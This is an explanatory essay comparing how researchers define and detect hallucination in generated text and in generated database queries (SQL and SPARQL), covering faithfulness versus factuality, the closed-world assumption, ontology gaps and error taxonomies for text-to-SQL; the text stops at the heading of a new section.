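# Hallucination in generated text and in generated database queries: what the two notions share, where they differ and how each is detected

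## Writing text and writing queries

In research on language models, *hallucination* usually means output that looks right but isn't, most often fluent text that is false or that nothing in the model's input supports. Researchers also use the word for database queries. A model asked to turn a question into a query may invent a column name, or produce a query that runs but answers a different question. Whether the two problems should share a name matters in practice because software can take apart and execute a query, but not a paragraph of English. *Handling Ontology Gaps in Semantic Parsing* (Bacciu, Damonte and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Amazon and Sapienza University of Rome, contrasts the two in a one-paragraph appendix. Judging that contrast requires knowing how a model produces each kind of output and what a query consists of.

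### One token at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list, usually tens of thousands long or longer. To get an output, software runs the network on the input, picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when it picks a special token that marks the end. If $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

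$$\Pr(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(y_i \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

No step in this loop looks anything up. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability because training on a lot of text has raised it. After "The crime rate of France is", some digits will also get higher probabilities than others, whether or not the training text contained the figure.

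The loop also works for things other than English. SQL, the standard language for querying databases made of tables, is text too, and a model can produce it in the same way. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, define the task in just these terms. Given a question $q$ and a description $S$ of the database, the system should output the most probable query:

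$$\hat{Q}=\arg\max_{Q}\Pr(Q\mid q,S)$$

They also require that the result of running $\hat{Q}$ match what the user meant. The formula does not guarantee this, because the most probable query according to the model may not be the one the user meant. Training can only bring the two closer together.

There are two common ways to get a query-writing model. One is to take an existing language model and train it further on questions paired with queries. Bacciu and colleagues did this with BART, a fairly small network designed for generating, translating and understanding text, using about 59,000 pairs. The other is to leave a large general model unchanged and put everything it needs in the prompt. In *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026), the prompt consists of an instruction, a description of the database, some worked examples and finally the question. In *MaskSQL* (2025), the model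 generates SQL from a simpler prompt built from the question and the database description.

A company's database may have too many tables for its full description to fit in the prompt. The system in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* therefore scores tables and columns for relevance to the question and includes only the highest-scoring ones. If this filter drops a column needed to answer the question, the model is in the same position as if the database lacked that column.

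### Two tasks

*Natural language generation* means producing text in a human language. Some older definitions restrict it to turning data into prose, such as writing a weather report from measurements. The term is now commonly used in a wider sense that also covers summaries, translations and answers to questions. *Semantic parsing* means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a machine can execute. When that expression is SQL, the task is called *text-to-SQL*. Dave and colleagues consider text-to-SQL closer to writing code or formal logic than to open-ended text generation.

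A chatbot's sentence goes straight to the person who asked, while a parser's query goes to a database engine, which runs it and returns a result. Many users see only that result and may not know what query produced it.

### A query in SQL

Suppose a shop has a table called `Orders`, with columns for the order's number, the customer, the date, the year and the amount paid. Dave and colleagues use such a table for the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The query, on three lines, is:

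```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM Orders
WHERE year = 2023;
```

The first line specifies what to return, here a count of rows. The second specifies the table to query, and the third keeps only the rows whose `year` is 2023. The general form of a SQL statement in *Text-to-SQL Oriented to the Process Mining Domain* (2025) also has a `GROUP BY` clause, which puts rows into groups, and a `HAVING` clause, which filters those groups.

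Each part of the question has a counterpart in the query. "How many" became `COUNT(*)`, and "in 2023" became the condition on the third line. A small error in this mapping can be hard to see. With `SUM(amount)` in place of `COUNT(*)`, the query would still run and return a single number, but the number would be the year's revenue.

### A query in SPARQL

Not every database consists of tables. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as three-part statements, each made of an item, a property and a value. Wikidata, the free knowledge base that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, is the best-known one. The query language for knowledge graphs is SPARQL, and this SPARQL query asks Wikidata for the population of France:

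```
SELECT ?population
WHERE {
  wd:Q142 wdt:P1082 ?population .
}
```

The question mark on the first line indicates a variable, whose value the database engine fills in. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), the current draft of the standard, explains that `SELECT` lists the variables to return and `WHERE` introduces the pattern that the engine must match against the stored statements. The third line is that pattern.

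Wikidata identifies things by number, so the line is unreadable without a key. *Basic SPARQL query*, a tutorial for Wikidata's query service, explains that the prefix `wd:` introduces an item and `wdt:` a property. Item Q142 is France, according to sparqlmodel's *Wikidata excerpt*, and a commented query on a University of Freiburg wiki explains property P1082 as "population". The line therefore says that France has a population and leaves the figure blank. The closing brace ends the pattern.

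Someone who wanted the population of France and got a Wikidata query with the wrong P-number (property identifier) would be unlikely to notice. Such errors are easier to notice in SQL, where column names are often words.

### The names a query may use

The *schema* of a database is the list of its tables and columns. The corresponding term for a knowledge base is *ontology*, the full set of entities, properties and relations that it can express. A *symbol* is any single name that a query may use, such as `Orders`, `year`, `wd:Q142` or `wdt:P1082`. Whether something has a name of this kind or is only part of the contents depends on the kind of database. In Wikidata, France is an entity with its own identifier, `wd:Q142`. In a table of countries, "France" would probably be a string in a cell, and a query would have to spell it exactly as the table does.

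*KQA Pro* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset that Bacciu and colleagues later used. Its knowledge base, a subset of Wikidata, has 16,960 entities and 794 *concepts*, which are classes of entities such as "basketball player". It connects them with 363 relations, such as "father", and describes them with 846 attributes, such as "height". It uses these symbols to record about 900,000 facts, such as that LeBron James is 206 centimetres tall. An editor can add facts without adding symbols, but a query cannot ask for a property that has no symbol, however many facts about other properties are added.

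The whole of Wikidata is far larger. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) counts 12,783 distinct properties in a copy from November 2025. Bacciu and colleagues point out that nobody can keep track of an ontology this large, so even experienced annotators struggle to tell whether the right symbol for a question exists.

Researchers score a parser by comparing its output with a *reference query*, or gold query, which the dataset records as correct for the question. A human annotator usually wrote it. A strict comparison checks whether the two queries match exactly, while a lenient one checks whether they return the same answer. Of the queries from Bacciu and colleagues' parser that ran, 85% passed the strict comparison and 93% passed the lenient one. The figures differ because two differently written queries can return the same answer, sometimes because they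 mean the same thing and sometimes by luck.

### Closed and open worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not. This conclusion relies on the *closed-world assumption* that any statement the database neither records nor implies is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, it would be unknown whether the flight connects the two cities.

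Reiter illustrated the benefit of the closed-world assumption with a school of four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C). The database holds four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. A person asked who does not teach B would say c and d. Under the open-world assumption the answer is nobody, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. To answer all such questions as a person would, the database would also have to store the eight negative facts. In a real database, negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones, so storing them all is often impractical. The closed-world assumption lets the database leave them out.

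The convention works only if, as Reiter put it, "there are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school were unsure whether a teaches C, it could not use the convention for that pair. An airline can easily meet this condition because it both runs the flights and keeps the list. The convention is much less safe for a knowledge base that volunteers fill in, where a missing date of death may only mean that nobody has entered it yet.

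In Bacciu and colleagues' account, a parser trained under the closed-world assumption treats the symbols it has as all the symbols there could be. This goes further than Reiter's assumption, which concerns the facts that a database could state with the *predicates* it has (properties or relations such as "teaches"). *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) separately lists a companion assumption, *domain closure*, which holds that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Neither assumption covers a predicate that the database lacks. For example, an airline database with no column for legroom does not imply that the seats have none. "Closed ontology", a phrase that Bacciu and colleagues also use, is therefore the more exact name for their problem.

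A parser learns the closed ontology from its training data. To make KQA Pro, Cao and colleagues used software to fill in templates from the knowledge base, producing each question, in stilted English, together with its query. They kept only questions with exactly one answer, then paid crowd workers to reword them in natural English. Each of the 117,970 resulting questions has a correct query because the same template produced both. Such data contains no examples where the correct output is no query at all.

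An airline decides which flights exist, so its list can be complete. Nobody decides what people will ask.

### The crime rate of France

Bacciu and colleagues' own example makes the difficulty concrete. A user asks, "What is the crime rate of France?" One system is a chatbot, which answers in a sentence. The other is a parser, which must write a query for a knowledge base that has a symbol for population and none for crime rate. (Their parser writes KoPL, a language of small functions that Cao and colleagues designed, but the SPARQL query above will do just as well.)

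The chatbot may give a number that no statistical office ever published, or a real number for the wrong year or country. It may give the right number but credit it to a report that does not contain it. It may also reply that it does not know the figure, since the model can produce that sentence like any other in English.

The parser, as Bacciu and colleagues describe it, has no such option, because its training included no output that means "this cannot be asked here". It may produce a broken query that the database engine rejects, or make up a property number for crime rate. In SPARQL, a made-up property need not cause an error. The pattern matches nothing, and a user who thinks like Reiter's airline clerk could take the empty result to mean that France has no recorded crime. The parser may also replace the missing symbol with one that exists and write the population query. That query is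 valid SPARQL, uses only real symbols and returns an accurate population figure, in the tens of millions.

A user might find that figure odd for a crime rate. If the parser had picked the unemployment rate instead, the answer would have been a modest percentage that looked plausible.

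## What hallucination means in generated text

If a chatbot makes up a crime rate for France, most people today would say that it hallucinated the figure. Researchers on summarisation and translation, who used the word before chatbots became popular, would first have checked whether the figure appears in the text the system was working from. By their standard, whether a sentence is a hallucination depends on whether that text supports it, not on whether the sentence is true.

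### From invented links to chatbots

"Hallucination" had a more positive meaning in computer vision, where researchers around 2000 used it for software that sharpens a blurred image by filling in plausible pixels. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) traces its use for language models to a 2015 blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. He had trained a network on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia text and used it to generate similar text, character by character. One sample contained a link to a Yahoo page that did not exist, and Karpathy explained that "the model just hallucinated it".

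The same post shows code generated by a network that Karpathy had trained on the Linux source code. The generated code often used undefined variables. Karpathy called this a common error and did not use the word hallucination, although an undefined variable is much the same as a made-up column name.

Translation researchers use "hallucination" for a translation that reads well but has little or nothing to do with the source text. This definition depends on having a source text to be faithful to, which Karpathy's networks did not have. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) place such output at the extreme end of translation errors. They describe two common types, detached output and oscillatory output (which repeats itself), and show that particular kinds of noise in the training data can produce both.

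Lee and colleagues turned this notion into a test in 2018, and *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applies it. The test uses BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Experimenters first find a sentence that the system translates tolerably, with a BLEU score of at least 20. They then disturb the system slightly, which the 2022 paper does by adding a placeholder for an unknown word to the part of the translation already written. If the score falls to 3 or less, they count the new translation as a hallucination. Measurements inside the network showed that it made little use of the original sentence in these cases.

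ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the word "hallucination" popular. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues note that the word then referred to inaccuracies and factual mistakes. This meaning is closer to Karpathy's example of an invented link than to anything the translation researchers were measuring.

### Unfaithful to a source

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they consider the most inclusive and standard definition. They distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source.

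Their example is a short news text about vaccines. According to the text, the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have begun. The summary "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" is an intrinsic hallucination because the year contradicts the text. "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is extrinsic because the text does not mention where the trials are taking place, though the statement may well be true.

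This split relies on reading the source under the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, the sentence about China would contradict the source, and there would be no extrinsic hallucinations.

The split between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, though they defined it slightly differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source, whether or not the result contradicts the source. One of their examples is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, which mentions Sadiq Khan as his main rival. A system's summary of it referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because the name and the office both come from the article. They also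 remark that one can't tell from the article whether Khan had ever been mayor, so the error would be extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition. The rates of intrinsic hallucination reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

Maynez and colleagues also measured how common hallucinations were. For each of 500 BBC articles, they collected five one-sentence summaries, four from different systems and one by a journalist. Three trained annotators marked every stretch of words that the article did not support, leaving out paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic.

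The journalists did no better, at 76.9%. Their "summaries" were the opening sentences of the articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The systems were trained on about 200,000 pairs of this kind, so their training data contained many unsupported additions. The journalists' additions were presumably true, however, whereas Maynez and colleagues reported that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because annotators judged whole sentences. A true date was counted as wrong if the same sentence also contained a false name, and a sentence counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed that it was.

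Hallucinations are far rarer in translation than in summarisation. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) suggests this may be because translation leaves a system less freedom. Part of the difference must also come from the definitions. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains one unsupported word, while a translation has to be detached from the original. Ji and colleagues take a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, and count the translation "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" as an extrinsic hallucination. A translation researcher who reserves the word for detached output would probably call it a bad translation.

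### From faithfulness to factuality

*Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, and *factuality* is agreement with the world. Some researchers used the two words interchangeably because they judged what was factual by the source. Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues in distinguishing the two.

A sentence can pass the test of truth and fail the test of faithfulness, or the reverse. The article about Goldsmith never gives the year of the election, so "Zac Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 London mayoral election" is unfaithful even though it is true. Maynez and colleagues call this a *factual hallucination*. If the article on vaccines had misprinted the year of the Ebola approval as 2018, a summary that repeated 2018 would be faithful but false.

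When a system had a source, researchers could judge its output by faithfulness to that source or by factual accuracy. A chatbot answering "What is the crime rate of France?" from memory has only the question, which contains almost nothing an answer could contradict. Ji and colleagues' survey contains an early attempt to extend the source-based definition of hallucination to such cases. They write that in research on generated answers to questions, the source is "the world knowledge", which makes being faithful the same as being factual.

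Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, doubts that this gives a definition anyone can apply. He argues that it is hard to identify any input that an essay or an open-ended answer is expressing, so the text can only be judged on whether it is objectively true. People will disagree about that for a political essay. The problem is smaller for crime rates, but even there two honest statistical offices may define a crime differently.

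### How much researchers disagree

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, for work on hallucination up to March 2024 and kept 103 papers. Only 44 of these defined the term, and only 29 adopted an existing framework. Across the 103 papers, they identified 31 conceptions of hallucination, each a different combination of features such as fluency, confidence, unfaithfulness and falsehood.

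But 87 of the 103 papers measured hallucination. Even if these included every paper that defined the term, at least 43 measured hallucination without defining it.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues surveyed 171 practitioners, most of them academics, with similar results. They asked respondents to define hallucination in their own words and sorted the answers into 12 frameworks. Most answers concerned factual accuracy and faithfulness to the input, and few respondents distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. More than 92% considered hallucination a weakness of language models, but about a tenth linked it to creativity, which is useful in fiction. The researchers recruited respondents through 15 American universities and their own networks, so the exact percentages matter less than the range of answers.

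### Sorting the errors by logic

Some of this disagreement is unnecessary, at least where a system's job is to put a fixed set of data into words. Van Deemter shows this with an example whose input contains three facts about a place called $x$: it is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its prices are low. A correct output is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant".

His classification uses only the relation "follows from". Write $I$ for the input and $O$ for the output. $I \models O$ means that $O$ follows from $I$: whenever the input is true, the output is true as well. Checking the relation in both directions gives these results:

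| Output | $I \models O$? | $O \models I$? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant | yes | yes | input and output match |
| x is an Italian restaurant | yes | no | too weak: the price is missing |
| x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | no | yes | too strong: "vegetarian" is added |
| x is a vegetarian restaurant | no | no | independent of the input |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | no | no | contradicts the input |

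The relation holds in neither direction for the vegetarian or the Norwegian restaurant, so a further check is needed to tell them apart. The output is a contradiction if the input implies that it is false ($I \models \neg O$). Calling an Italian restaurant Norwegian is a contradiction, provided that a restaurant has only one cuisine. Calling it vegetarian isn't, because an Italian restaurant may or may not be vegetarian.

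Earlier schemes blur some of these cases. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, adding "vegetarian" to an otherwise complete description and replacing the description with "vegetarian" both count as extrinsic, and there is no category for leaving out the price. Dušek and Kasner's 2020 scheme defines hallucination as output that does not follow from the input, and omission as input that does not follow from the output. But it gives the vegetarian and the Norwegian restaurant the same label, "hallucination and omission", although only the Norwegian one contradicts the data.

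Van Deemter acknowledges that his own version has limitations. It puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same category as "x is a vegetarian restaurant", because a change of subject can't be detected by logic alone. Vague words are also a problem. If the input gives a temperature above 22 degrees, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows. Figurative language is another difficulty, since "wall-to-wall sunshine" in a weather report adds walls to the data only if the phrase is read literally.

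The classification applies in full only when the output should express everything in the input. A summary should follow from the article but leaves some of it out, so the article should not follow from the summary. Most of the classification does not apply to a chatbot answering from memory, because there is no source text to compare the answer with. It can still identify an answer that contradicts itself or that is true whatever the facts are.

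### Confident errors

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start from these source-free answers and propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. An answer counts as confident if its wording does not explicitly express uncertainty, so neither "I don't know" nor "I'm not sure, but maybe 2021" is a hallucination. They argue that fluency is no longer a useful criterion because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. A confident error is also more dangerous, since it gives the reader no reason to check.

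They then divide the errors by asking each question again in other ways. The variants include paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different settings for how the software picks tokens. Let $r(c)$ be the model's response under condition $c$, where $c$ ranges over the original prompt and all the variants. If the response to the original prompt is not correct, the question gets one of three labels:

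- *Semantic illusion*: at least one $r(c)$ is correct.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no $r(c)$ is correct, and at least one expresses uncertainty.
- *Confabulation*: every $r(c)$ is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. In a semantic illusion, the model has the knowledge and answers correctly when the question is worded differently, whereas in a confabulation it lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. Testing more paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels.

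Kim and colleagues tried this on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia and other factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the questions the models failed led to semantic illusions, 36% to confabulations and 2% to expressions of uncertainty. The experimenters then added an instruction to the test set inviting the models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%.

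The large share of semantic illusions supports the case for rephrasing a question before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge. The change in the other two labels is more of a problem for the definition, because a single admission of uncertainty under any variant takes a question off the list of hallucinations, even if the user who asked the original question got a confident falsehood. The rules as written also have the opposite flaw. If the model replies "I don't know" to the original question and gets a paraphrase right, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. The labels are more useful for studying what a model can retrieve than for deciding whether a particular answer misled someone.

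Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They assigned each to one definition:

- any factual error, however confident: 40%
- confident or plausible error: 35%
- output unfaithful to a source or context: 21%
- output that contradicts itself: 4%

Three quarters of these papers judged a text against the facts, and only about a fifth still used the standard from summarisation. Kim and colleagues placed every paper in a category. They must have guessed some of the definitions if these papers defined hallucination as rarely as those that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined.

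The restriction to confident errors has support among researchers. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, and 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The distinction also matters for detection, because many detectors work by measuring uncertainty.

### Objections to the word

Ji and colleagues defend the metaphor because a psychological hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text similarly seems to be based on something when it is not. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues object that a language model has no sensory perception. They add that the word associates software faults with mental illness, which does not help efforts to reduce stigma, and that it can cause confusion in medicine, where it already has a meaning.

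There is no agreed replacement for the term "hallucination". In their survey, 54% of respondents preferred it or had no other term to suggest. Among the rest, 40% proposed *fabrication*. That would be less than a fifth of all respondents, although Kim and colleagues quote the 40% as if it applied to everyone. Some respondents disliked "fabrication" because it suggests intent, and preferred *confabulation*, the clinical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" only for errors that survive every rephrasing. Anyone comparing papers has to check which of these two senses of "confabulation" each one uses.

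### Hard cases

The year 2016 in the summary about Goldsmith is true but missing from the source article, which makes it an extrinsic hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definition. The summary also fails the one part of van Deemter's test that suits summaries, because it does not follow from the article. Kim and colleagues would not call the year a hallucination, because nothing in the summary is incorrect. Maynez and colleagues classify it as a hallucination but argue that such hallucinations are acceptable if they improve the summary. That may suit a news site, but a doctor reading a summary of a patient's file would want to know that a true-sounding detail came from somewhere else. A real person's phone number reproduced from the training data does harm because it is correct, and Ji and colleagues count even that as a hallucination because it was not in the input.

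Suppose a chatbot is asked when the first Ebola vaccine was approved and wrongly replies, "I'm not sure, but maybe 2021." The 40% of papers that count any factual error as hallucination would count this answer. Kim and colleagues would not, because the hedge warns the reader. This is reasonable for a person reading a single answer, but under their definition a model that began every answer with "I'm not sure" would never hallucinate, however often it was wrong. The hedge can also get lost when someone copies the date into a document. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty separately, which at least keeps such answers visible.

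In the article about Goldsmith, Boris Johnson is the current mayor of London and will step down the following year. A summary that calls Johnson the current mayor will always be faithful to the article, but it stopped being true when he left office. If a chatbot whose training data ends before the handover names Johnson when asked who the current mayor is, its answer is factually wrong. Kim and colleagues would call this a confabulation if no rephrasing of the question produced the right name, and they mention missing recent information as one cause of confabulation. But the chatbot has only repeated what was once correct, which is rather far from the invention that "confabulation" suggests in a clinic.

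A text can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane, which then arrives. If the hurricane was in the data that the forecast had to express, the text is too weak under his classification. The classification does not determine whether such an omission is an error in a summary, which has to leave things out, or in a free answer with no input.

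He therefore borrows from a logic of belief and communication. Let $q$ stand for "there will be a hurricane", $Cq$ for "the forecaster tells the listener that $q$", and $B$ for "the listener believes that". The listener is misinformed when

$$\neg Cq \;\wedge\; B(q \rightarrow Cq) \;\wedge\; q$$

A hurricane is coming, but the forecaster did not mention it. The listener believes that the forecaster would have mentioned a hurricane if one were coming, and so is in effect reading the forecast under the closed-world assumption.

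A half-truth works in a similar way. Van Deemter takes an example from work on the logic of lying, in which a man boasts of his permanent position at a company without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. None of the definitions based on factual error would count his boast as a hallucination. Van Deemter wrote in 2024 that no existing software for judging whether one text follows from another could detect the half-truth either.

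## What hallucination means in generated queries

A query makes no claim about the world, so it can't be false in the way a made-up crime rate is. Semantic parsing researchers use "hallucination" for invented names and for queries that retrieve something other than what the user asked for. Some also use it for syntax errors, typos and unnecessary steps.

### Four classes

Bacciu and colleagues sort a parser's hallucinations into four classes:

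- *In-ontology error*: the ontology has every symbol that the question needs, but the parser writes a wrong query anyway. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it uses the symbol for a place's weather instead of the one for its capital.
- *Out-of-ontology*: the question needs a symbol that the ontology lacks, as with the crime rate of France, so no correct query exists. This is an *ontology gap*.
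- *Out-of-domain*: the request has nothing to do with the parser's task. If someone tells a parser for factual questions to "Switch on the lights!", the right output is an empty query.
- *Non-executable output*: the database engine cannot run the query.

The classes overlap, because the second and third describe the request and the fourth describes the output. A question about crime rates can lead to a query that doesn't run. In Bacciu and colleagues' tests, 92.6% of the parser's queries ran when it had all the symbols it needed, but only 46.3% did when it lacked one. The other 53.7% of the ontology-gap questions therefore fall into two classes. They are the less worrying ones, since a user who gets no answer is not misled. Bacciu and colleagues left non-executable queries out of their hallucination-detection scores, because anyone can find them by running them.

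### The Columbus query

Bacciu and colleagues created ontology gaps by withholding some symbols, including "cause of death", from the parser's training. Their main example is the question of whether Christopher Columbus died from Covid before 2020.

A correct query would have to find Columbus, check that Covid was his cause of death and check that he died before 2020. The parser had no symbol for the second step and wrote a query that used "date of death" but left out the cause. If that query only checks whether Columbus died before 2020, the answer is yes, since he died in 1506. The user would conclude that Columbus died of Covid.

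The date of death is related to the question, so the query looks reasonable even to someone who reads it. In a second example, the parser had no symbol for "killed by" and filled the query with other symbols from its vocabulary, such as "place of birth". Bacciu and colleagues describe this as a complete misunderstanding of the question, but it may do less harm, because someone who asks who killed a person and gets the name of a town will probably notice the error.

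### Six types in text-to-SQL

Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, classified hallucinations in SQL according to the step at which they arise. In the first step, *schema linking*, the model matches words in the question to tables and columns. In the second, it builds the logic of the query around them. The types and their shares are:

| Step | Type | What goes wrong | Share |
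|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Schema contradiction | The query conflicts with the structure of the database | 30% |
| Schema | Attribute overanalysis | The query includes columns that nobody asked for | 49% |
| Schema | Value misrepresentation | The model imagines how the data are written | 24% |
| Logic | Join redundancy | The query combines more tables than it needs | 15% |
| Logic | Clause abuse | The query has an unneeded clause, such as `GROUP BY` | 25% |
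| Logic | Mathematical delusion | The model gets the arithmetic wrong, for example by imagining a function | 17% |

The shares add up to 160%, so one query can have several of these faults.

For attribute overanalysis, the question is "Which player is the tallest?" Both queries sort the players by height, tallest first, and keep the top row:

```
-- wrong
SELECT player_name, height
FROM Player ORDER BY height DESC LIMIT 1

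-- right
SELECT player_name
FROM Player ORDER BY height DESC LIMIT 1
```

For value misrepresentation, the user wants the race of the male superheroes with blue hair. The two queries differ only in their conditions:

```
-- wrong
WHERE colour.colour = 'blue' AND gender.gender = 'M'

-- right
WHERE colour.colour = 'Blue' AND gender.gender = 'Male'
```

The example of mathematical delusion is a question about a percentage. With the details cut out, the calculations are:

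```
-- wrong
DIVIDE(SUM(...), COUNT(...))

-- right
CAST(SUM(...) AS REAL) * 100 / COUNT(...)
```

`DIVIDE` is not a function in the database system used here. Even if it were, the wrong query would return a fraction, because it never multiplies by 100.

These faults vary widely in severity. The superhero query finds nobody, and the one with `DIVIDE` doesn't run, but the query about the tallest player gives the right name along with an extra fact. The example of clause abuse looks harmless too. A user wants the most valuable post among those a certain person voted on, and the wrong query groups the rows by post before sorting them. Grouping merges repeated rows for the same post, so the same post should still come first unless there is a tie.

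Qu and colleagues worked with GPT-4 and other models of its time. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions with reference queries, GPT-4 had an *execution accuracy* of 46%, meaning that 46% of its queries returned the same result as the reference. The error shares are for those models, and newer counts look rather different, especially for made-up names.

### Invented symbols and misused symbols

An *invented symbol* is a name the database does not have, such as `DIVIDE`. A *misused symbol* is a real name that doesn't match what the user asked about, such as the population property in a query about crime. Software can find invented symbols by checking names against a list of valid ones, but it has to work out what the question meant to find misused ones.

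The taxonomies blur this distinction. In Qu and colleagues' example of schema contradiction, the model looks for a column called `language` in a table of card sets. That column exists, but only in another table, although the category's name suggests invented columns. The "schema linking" class in *Query and Conquer* (2025) covers wrong matches between the question and the schema, and explicitly includes tables and columns that don't exist.

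Even the verb "hallucinate" is ambiguous. Bacciu and colleagues write that a parser hallucinates another symbol, meaning a real one, when it replaces the crime rate with the population. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses "schema hallucination" for a plausible name that does not exist.

Shen and colleagues count invention separately from other errors, so their figures give an idea of how common it is. They spent about 840 person-hours examining 4,602 queries that four text-to-SQL systems had got wrong on BIRD and on Spider, an easier benchmark. Their counts add up to 3,655 errors, excluding cases where the question, the reference query or the database was at fault. Of these errors, 94, or less than 3%, were invented functions, tables or columns. Another 421 came from returning the wrong columns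 or returning them in the wrong form, and 276 from choosing the wrong tables.

Invented names also became rarer with a better model. In the three set-ups that Shen and colleagues ran with both models, invented names made up 24 of 1,117 errors with GPT-3.5 and 2 of 640 with GPT-4o. These figures may be a little low, because about 40% of all the errors have no specific type. The queries with those errors needed a complete rewrite, and some could also contain invented names.

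Models seem to have more trouble with names in larger databases. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *DRL*, tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions about business databases with up to 177 tables. Of its 471 failures, 47 were invalid column references and 254, more than half, were errors of meaning or filtering. In one insurance company's database, at least seven unrelated tables have a column called `status`, so a model looking for lapsed policies could pick the wrong column without inventing anything.

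A model is much more likely to invent names when it can't see the real ones. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) reports a test on Oracle databases in which the model received only the question, with no description of the database. Of 500 queries, 488 failed to run, and 41 of the 50 failures examined by hand contained made-up names, such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY` where the real table was `ORDERS`.

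There is less evidence on newer models. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on questions about a retailer's data. The models answered between 45% and 51% correctly when given only the schema, and about 68% when also given a short guide to what the data mean. On the questions they got right only with the guide, their original queries had used real tables and columns and run without errors. Some of these queries had added up the stock counts for every day on record, which gave totals about a thousand times too high.

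They did not count the types of error, and they work for Cube, which makes software for maintaining such guides. But their account fits the trend in Shen and colleagues' figures. When a current model is given the schema, most of its mistakes probably involve names that exist in it.

Wikidata is different because a model without a list of identifiers has to produce Q937 for Albert Einstein from its training. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o 25 worked examples and no list. Its item numbers were correct 7% of the time and its property numbers 50% of the time. Its score on their measure of hallucinated identifiers was 81%, which fell to 5% when the system first looked up likely identifiers and put them in the prompt.

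When symbols are numbers, chance can determine whether a mistake produces an invented symbol or a misused one. A model that gets one digit of Einstein's number wrong may produce an identifier that doesn't exist or one that belongs to something else. Software that checks the number against a list will detect only the nonexistent identifier.

### Labels assigned by rule

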